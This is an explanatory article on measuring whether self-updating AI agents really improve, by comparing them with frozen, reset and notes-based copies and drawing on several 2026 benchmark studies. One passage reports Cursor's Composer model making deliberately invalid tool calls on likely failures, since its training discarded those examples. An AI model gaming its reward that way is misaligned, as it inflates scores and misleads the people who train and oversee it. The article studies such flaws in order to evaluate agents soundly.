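# Comparing a self-updating AI agent with a frozen copy of itself

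## Why a rising score does not show that an agent has learned

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by taking actions such as reading requests, looking things up, running commands and writing to people. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which people usually think of as finished before release, with fixed weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output). An updating agent keeps changing its weights, its stored memory or its scaffolding (the ordinary code around the model) based on what it experiences while people use it.

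Watching a self-updating agent's success rate is a poor way to tell whether its updates help, because much besides the agent changes over a few weeks. Evaluators therefore use a control, called a frozen copy or frozen twin. They save a copy of the agent at a stated moment, switch off the copy's updates, and run it over the same period as the original. The gap is the updating agent's score minus the frozen copy's score on a stated measure.

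### Where the changes sit

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways a released system can adapt into three levels, by where the adaptation is located.

- In-context: the system accumulates information over the turns of one session and loses it when the session ends. Every chatbot that remembers the start of a conversation does this.
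- Storage-based: the system writes to an external store and reads from it in later sessions. The memory feature in ChatGPT works this way, and so do the files of instructions, or "skills", that some agents keep.
- Parameter-based: the system's own parameters change after release, and the change persists.

One agent can combine all three. Pacchiardi and colleagues count the connections between an agent's parts as parameters, along with its weights, so an agent that rewrites its own scaffolding falls under the parameter level even if its weights stay the same. The term "parameter-based" in a paper therefore doesn't specify which parameters change. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude fine-tuning that a user orders once and new versions that a provider releases, because the system doesn't adapt continuously by itself in either case.

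How to build a control depends on whether the agent adapts in its context, its memory store or its weights. In-context adaptation disappears when a session ends, so it can't by itself explain an improvement over a month unless the sessions have been getting longer. A memory store is a set of files, which an evaluator can copy, read and edit. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Fazl Barez notes that a developer can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

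### Weight updating in deployed systems by late 2026

In January 2026, Barez described the normal life of a large model as a sequence of training, freezing, evaluation and deployment. The models behind Claude and ChatGPT did not learn from their conversations, and changes came in new versions that the developer had trained and tested separately. He thought continual learning at scale was still some way off for frontier models, but noted that companies disclose little about how often they update. In Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published on 27 October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni write that deployed models "remain largely static".

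The clearest exception comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on its users' behaviour. It uses reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher reward. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from people working with the current version, turns their reactions into reward signals, and adjusts all the weights. Staff then test the new version for regressions and release it if it passes. A cycle takes about five hours. The paper reports modest gains for Composer 1.5 from an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. In that test, 2.28% more of the agent's edits persisted in the codebase, and 3.13% fewer users sent a dissatisfied follow-up.

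Composer is a borderline case. Its users' experience drives the changes, and the update loop runs several times a day. But everyone uses the same model, each version stays fixed while people use it, and updates are tested before release, so it looks more like a model released very often than an agent that learns on the job.

Other companies sell a slower form of the same thing. According to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*, which relays a TechCrunch story, the startup Trajectory lets businesses retrain an open-source model on feedback about its work in their own applications. Harvey, which serves lawyers, and Rogo, which serves financial analysts, use the platform.

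The Google research framework gives a model an offline phase in which it moves recent information from short-term components into its long-term weights. The researchers have announced no plans to deploy it. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, they tested it on open models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the new facts came from documents rather than conversations with users.

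*Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors let a model with 27 billion weights edit those weights directly. Under their main protocol, the model submitted three edits in ten sessions. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 unseen maths problems. That was the best result from ten sessions on one family of models, and The Rio Times found no independent replication. Each session starts from the original weights, so the gains do not accumulate.

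Anyone who reads in late 2026 that an agent has improved with use should assume that its memory or scaffolding changed, unless told otherwise.

### States, inputs and the update rule

A little notation makes the comparison precise. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system by an internal state z, which takes in everything about it that can carry the past forward: weights, memories, settings, earlier inputs and outputs. The system receives an input x, produces an output y, and gets feedback r from its environment. With t counting tasks, and U standing for the update rule, one step looks like this:

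yₜ ~ p( · | zₜ, xₜ)

zₜ₊₁ = U(zₜ, xₜ, yₜ, rₜ)

In the first line, the system draws its output at random from a distribution that depends on its state and the input. The second line turns the old state into the next one. An updating agent's distribution of answers to the same question can therefore change between March and April. For a frozen copy, zₜ = z₀ for every t, so the distribution depends only on the input. Its answers to the same question still vary between runs, but only because the draw is random.

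Pacchiardi and colleagues mean this strictly, so z does not change even between two turns of a single conversation. A working agent can't meet that standard, because it has to remember earlier steps to finish a task with many steps. Evaluators can instead index z by task, so that zₜ is the state in which the agent begins task t, and a frozen copy discards whatever it accumulated during a task when that task ends. They still have to decide how much memory the copy starts with. Some also run a reset copy, whose memory and workspace they wipe before every task.

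### An agent that goes from 50% to 62%

Suppose an online shop uses a self-updating agent to answer customers, and the agent resolves 50% of its tickets in the first week of the month and 62% in the last. This rise does not show that the agent has learned, because an agent that has learned nothing could get the same numbers in any of the following three ways.

A support agent's score can rise because the tickets get easier. Suppose the agent resolves 80% of questions about where a parcel is and 20% of disputes about refunds. In the first week the two kinds arrive in equal numbers, so it resolves 50% overall. Then the holiday season starts and parcel questions grow to 70% of the total. The agent now resolves 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%, even though its success rate on each kind hasn't changed.

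A score can rise because the environment changed. Suppose an agent resolves 62% of tickets when the shop's order database responds and 2% when it times out. If the database times out on one ticket in five during the first week, the agent scores 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 2% = 50%. Once an engineer fixes the database, the score rises to 62% even if the agent has learned nothing. A new group of customers who write clearer messages could also raise the score, and that change would be harder to spot.

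The agent got more attempts. In the first week it had one try at each ticket and succeeded on half. Later the shop allowed a second try on 48% of the tickets where an automatic check had rejected the first. If half of those second tries work, the total is 50 + 50 × 0.48 × 0.5 = 62%. (This is generous, as tickets that defeat a first attempt are usually harder than average.)

A frozen copy from the first day of the month controls for all of these changes because it goes through them too. It gets the same holiday rush of parcel questions, uses the same repaired database, and has the same allowance of second tries. In each of the three cases it also finishes the month at 62%, so the gap between it and the self-updating agent is zero. The main advantage of a control is that the evaluator doesn't have to list everything that might have changed and correct for each item, so the comparison works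 even if the evaluator never thought of the database.

If the agent can retry tasks, both copies must have the same limits on attempts and computing time. If the updating agent then uses more of its allowance because it has learned to retry more often, the improvement comes from its updates and should count toward the score gap between the copies. The evaluator should report the extra attempts and computing time alongside that gap.

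Write A for the updating agent's score and F for the frozen copy's, at the start (0) and the end (T) of the month. The two are the same agent at the start, so A₀ = F₀ apart from chance, and the rise splits into two parts:

A_T − A₀ = (A_T − F_T) + (F_T − F₀)

The gap between the two agents' final scores is the part of the rise that came from the updates. The rest is the change any agent would have shown over the month without updates. If the updating agent rises from 50% to 62% and the frozen copy ends at 57%, then 5 of the 12 points came from the updates and 7 from other changes during the month. The comparison also works when the score does not rise. If the tickets had become harder, and the frozen copy had fallen to 43% while the updating agent stayed at 50%, the managers would have seen no change in the updating agent's score but a gap of 7 points between the two agents.

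Comparing the agent with a frozen copy does not correct a flawed measure. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's training system at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those calls never earned a negative reward. If the shop's dashboard had the same flaw, it would leave out tickets that end in an error. An updated agent that still resolved 50 of every 100 tickets, but ended 19 of its failures in an error, would score 50 out of 81, or 62%, while the frozen copy stayed at 50%. The updates would have caused the 12-point gap without resolving any more tickets.

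### Inputs that depend on what the agent did

So far, both copies have faced the same month of inputs. This is possible with outside inputs, which would have arrived whatever the agent had done before. For example, when a storm delays a thousand parcels and customers write in, each copy can draft a reply to the same message. The shop can send one of the replies, and the evaluator can score both. Outside inputs may change over time, as they do during the holiday rush, provided the agent did not cause the change.

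Many inputs, however, are induced, meaning that they depend on the agent's earlier actions. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. The environment may react to the agent's output, as when a customer reads its reply and answers. Or the agent may choose its next input itself, as when it decides which order record to open or which ticket to take from the queue.

A customer's answer responds to what the updating agent wrote, so it may not make sense as a reply to the frozen copy. For example, the customer might thank the frozen copy for a refund it did not offer. The evaluator could instead give each copy its own customers. The conversations would then make sense, but the two copies would no longer face the same tickets. The two runs would start to diverge even before the first update, because customers can reply differently to the same message from two identical copies.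 Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that such small differences may grow as the runs continue.

If the two copies get different mixes of tickets, the gap between their scores can have the wrong sign. Suppose the updating agent has improved from 80% to 85% on parcels and from 20% to 30% on refunds. Its customers notice that it handles refunds better and bring it more of them, until refunds make up 70% of its tickets. It then resolves 0.3 × 85 + 0.7 × 30 = 46.5% of its tickets. The frozen copy still gets an even mix and resolves 50%, so the gap is −3.5 points. If both copies got the same even mix, the updating agent would resolve 57.5% and the gap would be +7.5 points.

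Both numbers are correct. The gap of +7.5 measures how much the updates improved the agent on a given set of tickets, which is probably what someone deciding whether an update method works wants to know. The gap of −3.5 measures how the resolution rate changes when the shop turns updating on, including the consequences of doing so, and is probably what someone planning next quarter's staffing needs. It is an error to measure one and report it as the other.

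An agent that chooses its own inputs can also raise its score by picking easier work. To guard against this, the evaluator tests saved states, or checkpoints, of both copies on a probe set, which is a fixed set of tasks kept out of the experience stream (the sequence of tasks, observations and feedback the agent receives). Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly recommend suspending the system's learning at regular intervals to test it.

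Most real agents receive all three kinds of input, often within one ticket. The customer's first message comes from outside, the agent chooses which records to read, and the customer then reacts to the agent's reply.

| Kind of input | Example in the shop | Comparison that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside input | A storm delays parcels and customers write in | Shared-stream comparison: both copies receive the same recorded inputs |
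| Induced input, from an environment that reacts | A customer answers the agent's last reply | Own-stream comparison: each copy acts in its own instance of the environment, from the same starting state |
| Induced input, chosen by the agent | The agent picks its next ticket from the queue | Own-stream comparison, with a probe set for checkpoints of both copies |

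## Choosing what the frozen copy keeps

An agent's past work can affect its later work through its weights, scaffolding, memory and workspace, so an evaluator who switches off its updates must still decide what happens to each. The shop's support agent has a workspace containing the files it produces as it works, such as refund templates, a spreadsheet of late parcels and drafts. The workspace is the hardest to handle because an agent fills it just by doing its job. Last week's spreadsheet helps with this week's complaint even if the agent has no procedure for learning.

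| Control | What the copy carries from task to task | What its gap to the updating agent measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reset copy | Nothing: memory and workspace return to their starting state before every task | The value of carrying anything forward, by any means |
| Frozen copy, fixed at its snapshot | The memory and files it had when the evaluator copied it, with nothing added | The value of everything the agent gathered since the snapshot, files included |
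| Frozen copy with a live workspace | The files it goes on producing, and often its transcripts, with the update procedure off | The value of the update procedure on top of kept files |
| Notes copy, for agents that update weights | The original weights, plus the same experience as notes or context | The value of putting experience into weights instead of text |

### Reset, Frozen and Evolving

In *EvoLink-Bench* (November 2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues ran three of these arms side by side. The benchmark consists of long streams of tasks, with later tasks depending on earlier ones. The first of its two levels, L1, tests knowledge that an agent can write down. In a typical thread, a user explains how to grade evidence and, many tasks later, asks the agent to grade new findings without repeating the rule. The rule may be corrected in between. The second level, L2, tests capabilities such as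 writing code, analysing data, serving customers or training a machine-learning model. Each capability comes up in several tasks that need the same procedure.

Chen and colleagues describe an agent as a model π, a harness H (their word for scaffolding), a persistent context C and an external state W, which includes the workspace. Doing a task changes W directly. The update procedure U then rewrites the other three, using the record of the task τ and its score r:

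(πₜ₊₁, Hₜ₊₁, Cₜ₊₁) = U(πₜ, Hₜ, Cₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

The Reset condition runs a reset copy with U off. In the Frozen condition, the agent keeps its workspace and state from task to task, but U stays off. In the Evolving condition, it keeps both and U is on, if the framework has such a procedure. The Frozen agent's files still accumulate, and C can grow by the bare record of past tasks, so the agent is not frozen in the strict sense, where nothing in the state changes. But it can't distil that record into new memory entries, skills or instructions.

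Two differences between mean scores M, on a scale of 0 to 100, summarise each result:

Δ(persist) = M(Frozen) − M(Reset)

Δ(E−F) = M(Evolving) − M(Frozen)

They add up to the difference between Evolving and Reset, which is all that a study with only a reset copy can see.

The experiment ran three language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, in five agent frameworks each. Four frameworks (Hermes, Prime Agent, Adaptive Auto-Harness and OpenCode) were the same for every model, and the fifth was specific to the model, such as OpenAI's Codex for GPT-6.1 Terra. Each combination of framework and condition had 325 tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, 325 with GLM-5.3 and 659 with GPT-6.1 Terra. Across five frameworks and three conditions, that makes 19,635 scored slots, where a slot is one task position under one framework and one condition. The benchmark's own description lists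 252 L2 tasks in 18 streams, but the GPT-6.1 Terra runs contain 290 L2 tasks in 24 streams.

### Where the rise comes from

The L1 scores with GPT-6.1 Terra show what the middle condition is for.

| Framework | Reset | Frozen | Evolving | Frozen − Reset | Evolving − Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 45.31 | 81.68 | 86.99 | +36.37 | +5.31 |
| Prime Agent | 52.36 | 62.95 | 85.91 | +10.59 | +22.95 |
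| Adaptive Auto-Harness | 77.51 | 90.68 | 87.64 | +13.17 | −3.04 |
| Codex | 81.19 | 90.98 | 87.64 | +9.79 | −3.33 |
| Hermes | 51.00 | 56.18 | 56.53 | +5.18 | +0.35 |

OpenCode gains almost 42 points between Reset and Evolving, and 36 of them come from letting the agent keep its files and state. A reset copy scores low because the evaluator has removed information it needs, such as a grading rule from ten tasks ago. Comparing it with the updating agent therefore mostly shows that the tasks need some kind of memory.

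Prime Agent shows the opposite pattern, with about two thirds of its rise appearing only in the Evolving condition. Adaptive Auto-Harness and Codex seem to gain 10 and 6 points from evolving when compared with a reset copy, but both lose about 3 points when compared with the frozen copy. Across all three models and both levels, Evolving beats Reset but loses to Frozen in seven of the 30 combinations of model, framework and level.

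The middle condition matters much less on the capability tasks. With GPT-6.1 Terra, keeping state raises the L2 score of Adaptive Auto-Harness by 0.09 points and OpenCode's by 0.07, and lowers Codex's by 0.38. Most of these tasks don't depend on earlier ones, so a reset copy misses less. For the same three frameworks, the Evolving scores are 3 to 8 points higher than the Frozen ones. An evaluator can't tell in advance which situation applies, so there is good reason to run both controls.

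Chen and colleagues write, "Neither contrast is interpreted as a causal estimate of a learning algorithm". The DeepSeek and GLM results mix older runs with replacement runs on several versions of the software, nobody certified that the arms had equal budgets, and there are no repeated runs to show how much scores vary by chance. Some frameworks with no learner to switch on still scored several points apart under Frozen and Evolving, and some gaps changed sign between the middle and the end of a stream or on held-out tasks. These problems could explain the differences of 3 to 5 points in the last column of the table, but probably not OpenCode's 36 points.

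### What a reset copy alone credits to learning

Many benchmarks have no middle condition. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system in two modes on the same problems. In the stateful run the system could draw on everything that came before. In the stateless run it met every problem as if it were the first. The gain on problem t is the difference in reward:

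gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless)

One of the six tasks consists of 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The database uses obscure names, such as "vrf" for the column that records verified purchases. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of those 15 it leaves unused. A stateful system can learn the naming scheme once, while a stateless one has to rediscover it for every question.

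Asawa and colleagues write that this difference isolates the contribution of accumulated state. It does, but that state includes a plain transcript. Their highest gain came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole conversation history left in the context. This system closed 25.4% of the gap between the stateless score and the maximum, though it has no procedure for deciding what to remember or revising what it knows. In EvoLink-Bench, a gain like that would fall entirely under Frozen minus Reset, not Evolving minus Frozen.

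The benchmark includes a system that only keeps its transcript, which can serve as the missing middle arm when testing systems that manage a memory. With GPT-5.4, the transcript system earned a normalised reward of 20.1%. Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the relevant ones, earned 15.1%, a notepad that the model edits itself earned 8.0%, and ACE, which maintains a written playbook, earned 4.6%. All three memory systems improved on their own stateless runs (Mem0 by 20.2%), so each would appear to have learned if the stateless run were the only control. But none did better than the transcript system, so the results show no benefit from managing memory, though the margins of error for Mem0 and the transcript system overlap.

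Another weakness of gain is that it can grow because the stateless run does badly. On the database task, the stateless reward often fell to zero while the stateful reward stayed above zero, and most of the gain came from those cases.

In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents sequences of 100 related tasks in fields such as law and finance. After each task the agent received feedback and could write or revise skills. These agents earned a higher normalised reward than a reset copy in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field. For GPT-5.3-Codex in three of the fields, the researchers then added an arm that followed the same sequence and got the same feedback, but could not write skills. The reset arm averaged 0.466, the arm without skills 0.605 and the arm with skills 0.602, so the whole advantage over the reset copy appeared even without skill-writing.

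The average across the three fields may hide a real effect. In healthcare, skills doubled the score on tasks that a program checks, from 0.25 to 0.50. On open-ended answers marked against a rubric, the arm without skills did better in all three fields. An agent might do well to write skills for program-checked tasks but not for open-ended ones.

A reset copy is less misleading when nothing passes between tasks except what the learning method stores. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStream*, drew 50 tasks from each of six existing benchmarks and fed them to agents as streams. Their "evolution gain" compares a model with its accumulated state S to the same model with an empty state on every task:

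Δ = Perf(M, Q, S) − Perf(M, Q, ∅)

M is the model and Q is the stream. The agents start with an empty S and the tasks leave no files for one another, so a copy frozen on the first day is the same as a reset copy. The gain attributed to the learning method still includes any effect the raw record of earlier attempts would have had by itself, because no arm keeps that record without distilling it.

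Even with this lenient control, the methods often scored below the baseline. On GPT-5.4, which averaged 45.8% with an empty state, only one of the five methods, A-Mem, beat the baseline in all three kinds of stream. Its best average was 50.4%, in a stream that mixed all six benchmarks. Nearly all of that gain came from one customer-service benchmark, where the score rose from 50% to 76%, with a spread of ±21.6 over three random orderings. ReasoningBank, which stores reasoning strategies, and AutoSkill, which stores skills, scored below the baseline in every stream.

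### When the agent updates its weights

For an agent that retrains itself on its experience, switching off training removes two things together: the weight changes, and any benefit from the experience that the agent could have had by reading it. Take the month in which the shop's agent finished at 62% and its frozen copy at 57%, and suppose the updates consisted of fine-tuning on every resolved ticket. A third arm can split those 5 points. The evaluator takes the original weights and gives the model the same tickets and outcomes as notes, or as plain text in its context. If N is this copy's score,

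A_T − F_T = (A_T − N_T) + (N_T − F_T)

If the frozen copy that keeps the notes scores 61%, reading the notes added 4 points and training added 1 more. The shop may then prefer the notes, since it can inspect and delete them.

In July 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere ran something close to this comparison in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026). They turned existing language-model benchmarks into successive stages, let a method update the system after each stage, and tested the result on earlier and later stages too. Most of the work used one open model with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B. Two methods left its weights alone and rewrote its instructions: GEPA, which repeatedly mutates a prompt and keeps the best version, and ACE. Four changed all the weights. SFT trains on correct answers, SDFT does so while pulling the model towards its own previous version,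 GRPO is reinforcement learning on scored attempts, and SDPO trains on comparisons between the model's better and worse answers. (Two further methods compress context, and they added little.)

The results depended on what changed between stages. When the stages were unrelated tasks (using tools, then financial questions, then biology), GEPA raised the financial score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above the untrained model's.

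The ranking changed when the stages were monthly revisions of facts in Wikipedia. GEPA was best at learning changed facts, scoring 0.24 on the last revision, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15, and the researchers concluded that its pull towards its old beliefs corrupts knowledge that should not have changed.

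Results in the paper's appendix contradict that last conclusion. Many Wikipedia edits only reformat an entry, and the original scoring gave no credit for partly correct answers. After the researchers filtered out cosmetic edits and used a continuous score, SDFT no longer damaged unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones. GRPO and SDPO learned a little, scoring about 0.22 against 0.17 for the untrained model.

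Two other results in the paper are also weaker evidence than they look. In one test, the model predicted from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days, and SDFT's accuracy on future years climbed to about 62%. But each year had only 50 test reports, and only one future year is left near the end of the sequence, so the standard error there is about 7 points. In the test with a web-browsing agent, both written notes and fine-tuning beat the untrained baseline. But the notes went to a model with 32 billion parameters, while the fine-tuned model had 8 billion and learned from a stronger teacher's successful runs, not from its own experience. The test therefore shows that both methods can help, but not which helps more.

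In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the notes were a prompt or playbook that the method rewrote at each stage, and a rewrite can discard what an earlier stage taught. ACE also lost to a plain transcript in Asawa and colleagues' tests, so a weight update that beats an ACE playbook may still lose to the unedited record. A fairer control would give the notes copy the raw experience where it fits in the context, with a curated version as a second arm where it doesn't. A model larger than Qwen3-8B would probably make better use of either, and the researchers warn that their comparison may come out differently at larger scale.

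### The day of the copy

The gap also depends on when the evaluator takes the copy. Suppose the shop released its agent three months ago and now runs four versions on the same week of tickets. The release version resolves 51% of them, the version from the first of this month 57%, the version from before last night's update 63%, and the current version 62%.

The current agent scores 11 points higher than the release version, and the shop can use this gap to judge whether three months of updating have been worth the effort. It scores 5 points higher than the version from the first of the month, which shows whether updating is still worthwhile. It scores 1 point lower than yesterday's version, which is relevant to whether the shop should roll back last night's update. Cursor's regression tests on Composer also compare a new version with its immediate predecessor. This comparison needs by far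 the most tickets because a single update usually changes the score very little. If all four versions get the same tickets, the gaps add up, so the 11 points consist of 5 from this month and 6 from the two months before.

An older copy with a memory isn't a neutral reference, because memories go out of date. Halfway through the database task in *Continual Learning Bench*, a migration renames the tables and changes the format of some columns. A copy frozen just before that point would have notes that are now wrong, and could do worse than a reset copy with no notes. The updating agent's lead would then be partly due to the harm those notes do to the frozen copy. That lead is still the right measure for deciding whether to switch updating off tomorrow and leave the memory in place, but the reset copy is a better reference for deciding whether the agent should have had a memory in the first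 place. The updating agent may have the same problem, since Asawa and colleagues often saw systems hold on to early mistaken beliefs after feedback had contradicted them.

### Retries, tokens and compute

Treating the self-updating agent and its frozen copy equally first requires giving them the same number of attempts per task. EvoLink-Bench allowed up to three submissions per task in every condition, with feedback after each failure. In the DeepSeek V4 Flash runs, 59.7% of tasks passed on the first submission, and the second and third added 6.7 percentage points. The later submissions added 6.0 points with GLM-5.3. Giving only one agent the extra submissions could therefore raise its pass rate by about six points, which is as large as many of the differences between the Evolving and Frozen scores.

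Copies with the same number of retries can have different chances of recovering from a failure, depending on which files they keep. In one EvoLink-Bench stream, an agent had to summarize its earlier work on a product recall and submitted nothing. On its second attempt, it opened reports it had completed up to 15 tasks earlier, used them to write the summary, and passed. No update procedure ran between the two attempts. A frozen copy with a live workspace could have done the same, but a reset copy with three attempts would have found an empty folder each time.

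Learning also costs money, because an agent that reflects on each task, extracts lessons and edits its skills makes model calls that a frozen copy doesn't. EvoLink-Bench limited each L1 task to 12 model calls, 16 tool calls and 600 seconds, but didn't count the learning step after each task toward those limits. If the evaluator matches only the per-task limits, the gap between the two agents shows how updating affects the quality of the work, ignoring the cost of learning. If the evaluator matches total spending, the frozen copy can use the money saved on reflection for more attempts or a longer search, and the gap shows whether updating is a good use of that money.

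In *Continual Learning Bench*, ACE on GPT-5.4 cost $62.80 per run and captured 8.6% of the available gain, while keeping the transcript cost $18.40 and captured 20.1%.

Stated budgets also need checking against what the runs used. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* describes giving every method on a given benchmark the same compute budget per stage. Its appendix lists about 16 optimiser steps per stage for the weight-training methods and 50 for one of the context-compression methods, while the prompt-rewriting methods used models through a paid online service. It is unclear in what unit these budgets are equal. Chen and colleagues are more open about this problem. Their frameworks counted usage differently and kept incomplete records of failed requests, so they report limits and don't claim that the arms used equal amounts.

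### Checking that the updating agent changed

An agent can save no updates even when updating is switched on. To check for this, Chen and colleagues computed a digest, a short fingerprint of a set of files, of each agent's learning state before and after every task in the Evolving condition. The learning state comprised the memory, skills and harness files that the update procedure may write, and they stored it separately from the workspace. If the two digests match, the agent saved nothing from that task.

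After tasks in which the agent had failed at least once, Prime Agent's learning state changed in 119 of 123 cases with DeepSeek V4 Flash and in 130 of 133 with GLM-5.3. For Adaptive Auto-Harness, the counts were 73 of 110 and 86 of 93. Hermes's learning state did not change in any of the 125 cases with DeepSeek or the 93 with GLM. It tried to run its update procedure, but several attempts did not finish and the system rolled them back.

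Hermes nevertheless scored 13.85 points higher under Evolving than under Frozen on the L2 tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and 6.35 points higher on L1. Hermes had saved nothing, so the difference came from something other than an update, such as chance, a change of software version or unequal budgets. Without the fingerprints, an evaluator would have reported it as learning. The audit did not cover GPT-6.1 Terra, so OpenCode's 5.31-point difference in the table of L1 scores may not have come from an update either.

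How such an audit is done affects its result. Adaptive Auto-Harness also writes a log of its own updates, and counting changes to that log would have raised its total from 73 to 76. Where a snapshot was missing, Chen and colleagues left the task out of the count, because treating it as unchanged would have understated the updating. They could not have relied on token counts instead, because 172 of Prime Agent's updates with GLM-5.3 changed the saved state while the learning-token counter read zero. For an agent that updates its weights, the equivalent check is to compare the weight files. The model that edited its own weights in Fan and Liu's experiment submitted three edits in ten sessions, so at least seven sessions left the weights unchanged.

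A changed fingerprint shows that the agent saved something, but not that what it saved is useful. After one programming task where all three submissions failed, Adaptive Auto-Harness wrote itself a skill that recommends submitting raw source code with no formatting or explanation. The file was still there, unchanged, when the next task began, but the record doesn't show that the model read it or that the advice was right.

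To settle that, an evaluator can start a later task twice from the same saved state and with the same budget, once with the lesson and once with it deleted. Keeping the lesson in storage but blocking its retrieval separates the effect of reading it from the effect of having a bigger store. Deleting an old workspace file instead shows how much the agent's success depends on that file. Chen and colleagues recommend all three tests for future work but did not run any of them.

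## Taking checkpoints and testing them

An evaluator needs a checkpoint to run a task twice from the same saved state, once with a lesson and once without it. Checkpoints also let the evaluator give the agent and its frozen copy identical tasks at several points in a month. The ticket stream doesn't allow this, because the agent normally sees each ticket once and the mix of tickets keeps changing.

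### The procedure

1. **Reserve the probe set before the stream begins.** The shop might set aside 200 old tickets and remove close copies of them from the stream. Some update methods keep an edit only if it raises the score on a validation set. Those validation tasks can't double as probes, because the method has already selected edits that suit them.
2. **Save the state.** The best moment is between two tasks, after any pending update has finished. A snapshot taken halfway through an update may hold new memory entries and an old index.
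3. **Switch updates off.** The evaluator loads the saved state into a separate copy and disables everything that writes to it, including background jobs that tidy the memory overnight. Fingerprints taken before and after the test will show whether something still wrote to it.
4. **Run the probes from a clean environment.** The evaluator resets the order database and reloads the checkpoint before every probe. Otherwise the agent might solve the seventh probe with a file it made during the sixth.
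5. **Discard the traces.** Scores go into the evaluator's records, but the transcripts, feedback and new files must not reach the agent. An agent that kept them would see the same 200 tickets at every checkpoint and learn the test.
6. **Resume.** The original agent continues from the saved state as if nobody had tested it.

The frozen copy takes the same probes under the same rules. Its expected score on fixed tasks in a clean environment doesn't change, so the evaluator could test it once, with many repeats. Testing it again at each checkpoint takes more work but reveals outside changes, such as a provider altering the model behind an online service.

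### What a checkpoint has to hold

Resuming an agent takes more information than testing it.

| Part | What it holds | What breaks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's parameters or, for a model that a provider hosts, its exact version name | The evaluator tests a different model, or none if the provider has retired that version |
| Optimiser state | Running averages of recent weight adjustments, the step count and the learning rate | Probe scores stay the same, but resumed training takes different steps |
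| Memory | Stored entries, the index for searching them, and experience waiting for processing | The copy lacks lessons that the original had, or has them and can't retrieve them |
| Scaffolding | Prompts, skills, tools, control code and their settings | The agent works with the wrong tools or fails to start |
| Workspace | Files from earlier tasks | Tasks that build on those files fail, which looks like forgetting |
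| Random seeds | The state of the generators that pick outputs and shuffle training examples | Nobody can repeat the run exactly, and two resumed runs differ by chance |

All the scaffolding in a checkpoint, including code and settings, has to be saved at the same moment. *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent edited a settings file to pass a new option to a piece of its own code that did not yet accept it. All ten tasks in the next batch failed before the agent had started on them. An evaluator who restores code and settings saved at different times can cause the same failure and wrongly attribute it to the agent's learning.

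Evaluators can't always restore the seeds, since a provider may not expose them. Even with the same seeds, outputs can differ because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order. Evaluators therefore run each probe several times and average the results.

### SEAGym's snapshots

SEAGym is an environment for evaluating agents that rewrite their scaffolding and memory while the model's weights stay fixed. Zheng and colleagues drew command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They used 80 tasks for training, 35 for validation and another 55 from the same sources as a held-out test. A further 80 questions, on computer science and engineering, tested transfer to other fields.

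The environment saves the starting agent as the first snapshot. The agent then works through the 80 training tasks in batches of 20 and updates itself after each batch, so five passes produce 20 updates. After each pass, the environment freezes the agent and runs it on the validation tasks. The update procedure never receives the validation results. At the end, the starting agent and a later snapshot both take the held-out tests.

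The main experiment compared three update methods on DeepSeek V4 Flash. ACE is a playbook method, TF-GRPO stores lessons from comparing groups of attempts, and AHE edits the whole harness, including tools and control code. The table gives success rates for the starting agent and for the snapshot that did best on validation.

| Method | Validation (35 tasks) | Held-out, same sources (55 tasks) | Held-out, other fields (80 tasks) |
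|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | 40.0% → 57.1% | 40.0% → 49.1% | 22.5% → 28.8% |
| ACE | 37.1% → 40.0% | 30.9% → 34.5% | 22.5% → 25.0% |
| TF-GRPO | 31.4% → 48.6% | 30.9% → 34.5% | 26.3% → 23.8% |

AHE and TF-GRPO both gained 17.1 points on validation, but on held-out tasks from the same sources, AHE solved five more than at the start and TF-GRPO two more. Validation gains overstate improvement here because choosing the best of several noisy scores tends to pick a lucky one. The noise was large enough that AHE's starting score on the same 35 validation tasks ranged from 37.1% to 42.9% over the four runs Zheng and colleagues did with different batch sizes.

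AHE's saved snapshots were also replayed on the 80 training tasks to see what the agent had kept. The starting agent solved 34, and the snapshots from the five successive passes solved 38, 37, 42, 6 and 43.

A software fault caused the collapse to 6. An update had changed how AHE's control code inserted messages into the conversation, and the new format broke the program that counted tokens, so 66 of the 80 runs ended in an error. The last update repaired the format. An evaluator who tested only the first and last snapshots would have reported a gain of nine tasks and missed the collapse. Stopping after the fourth pass would have shown a loss of 28.

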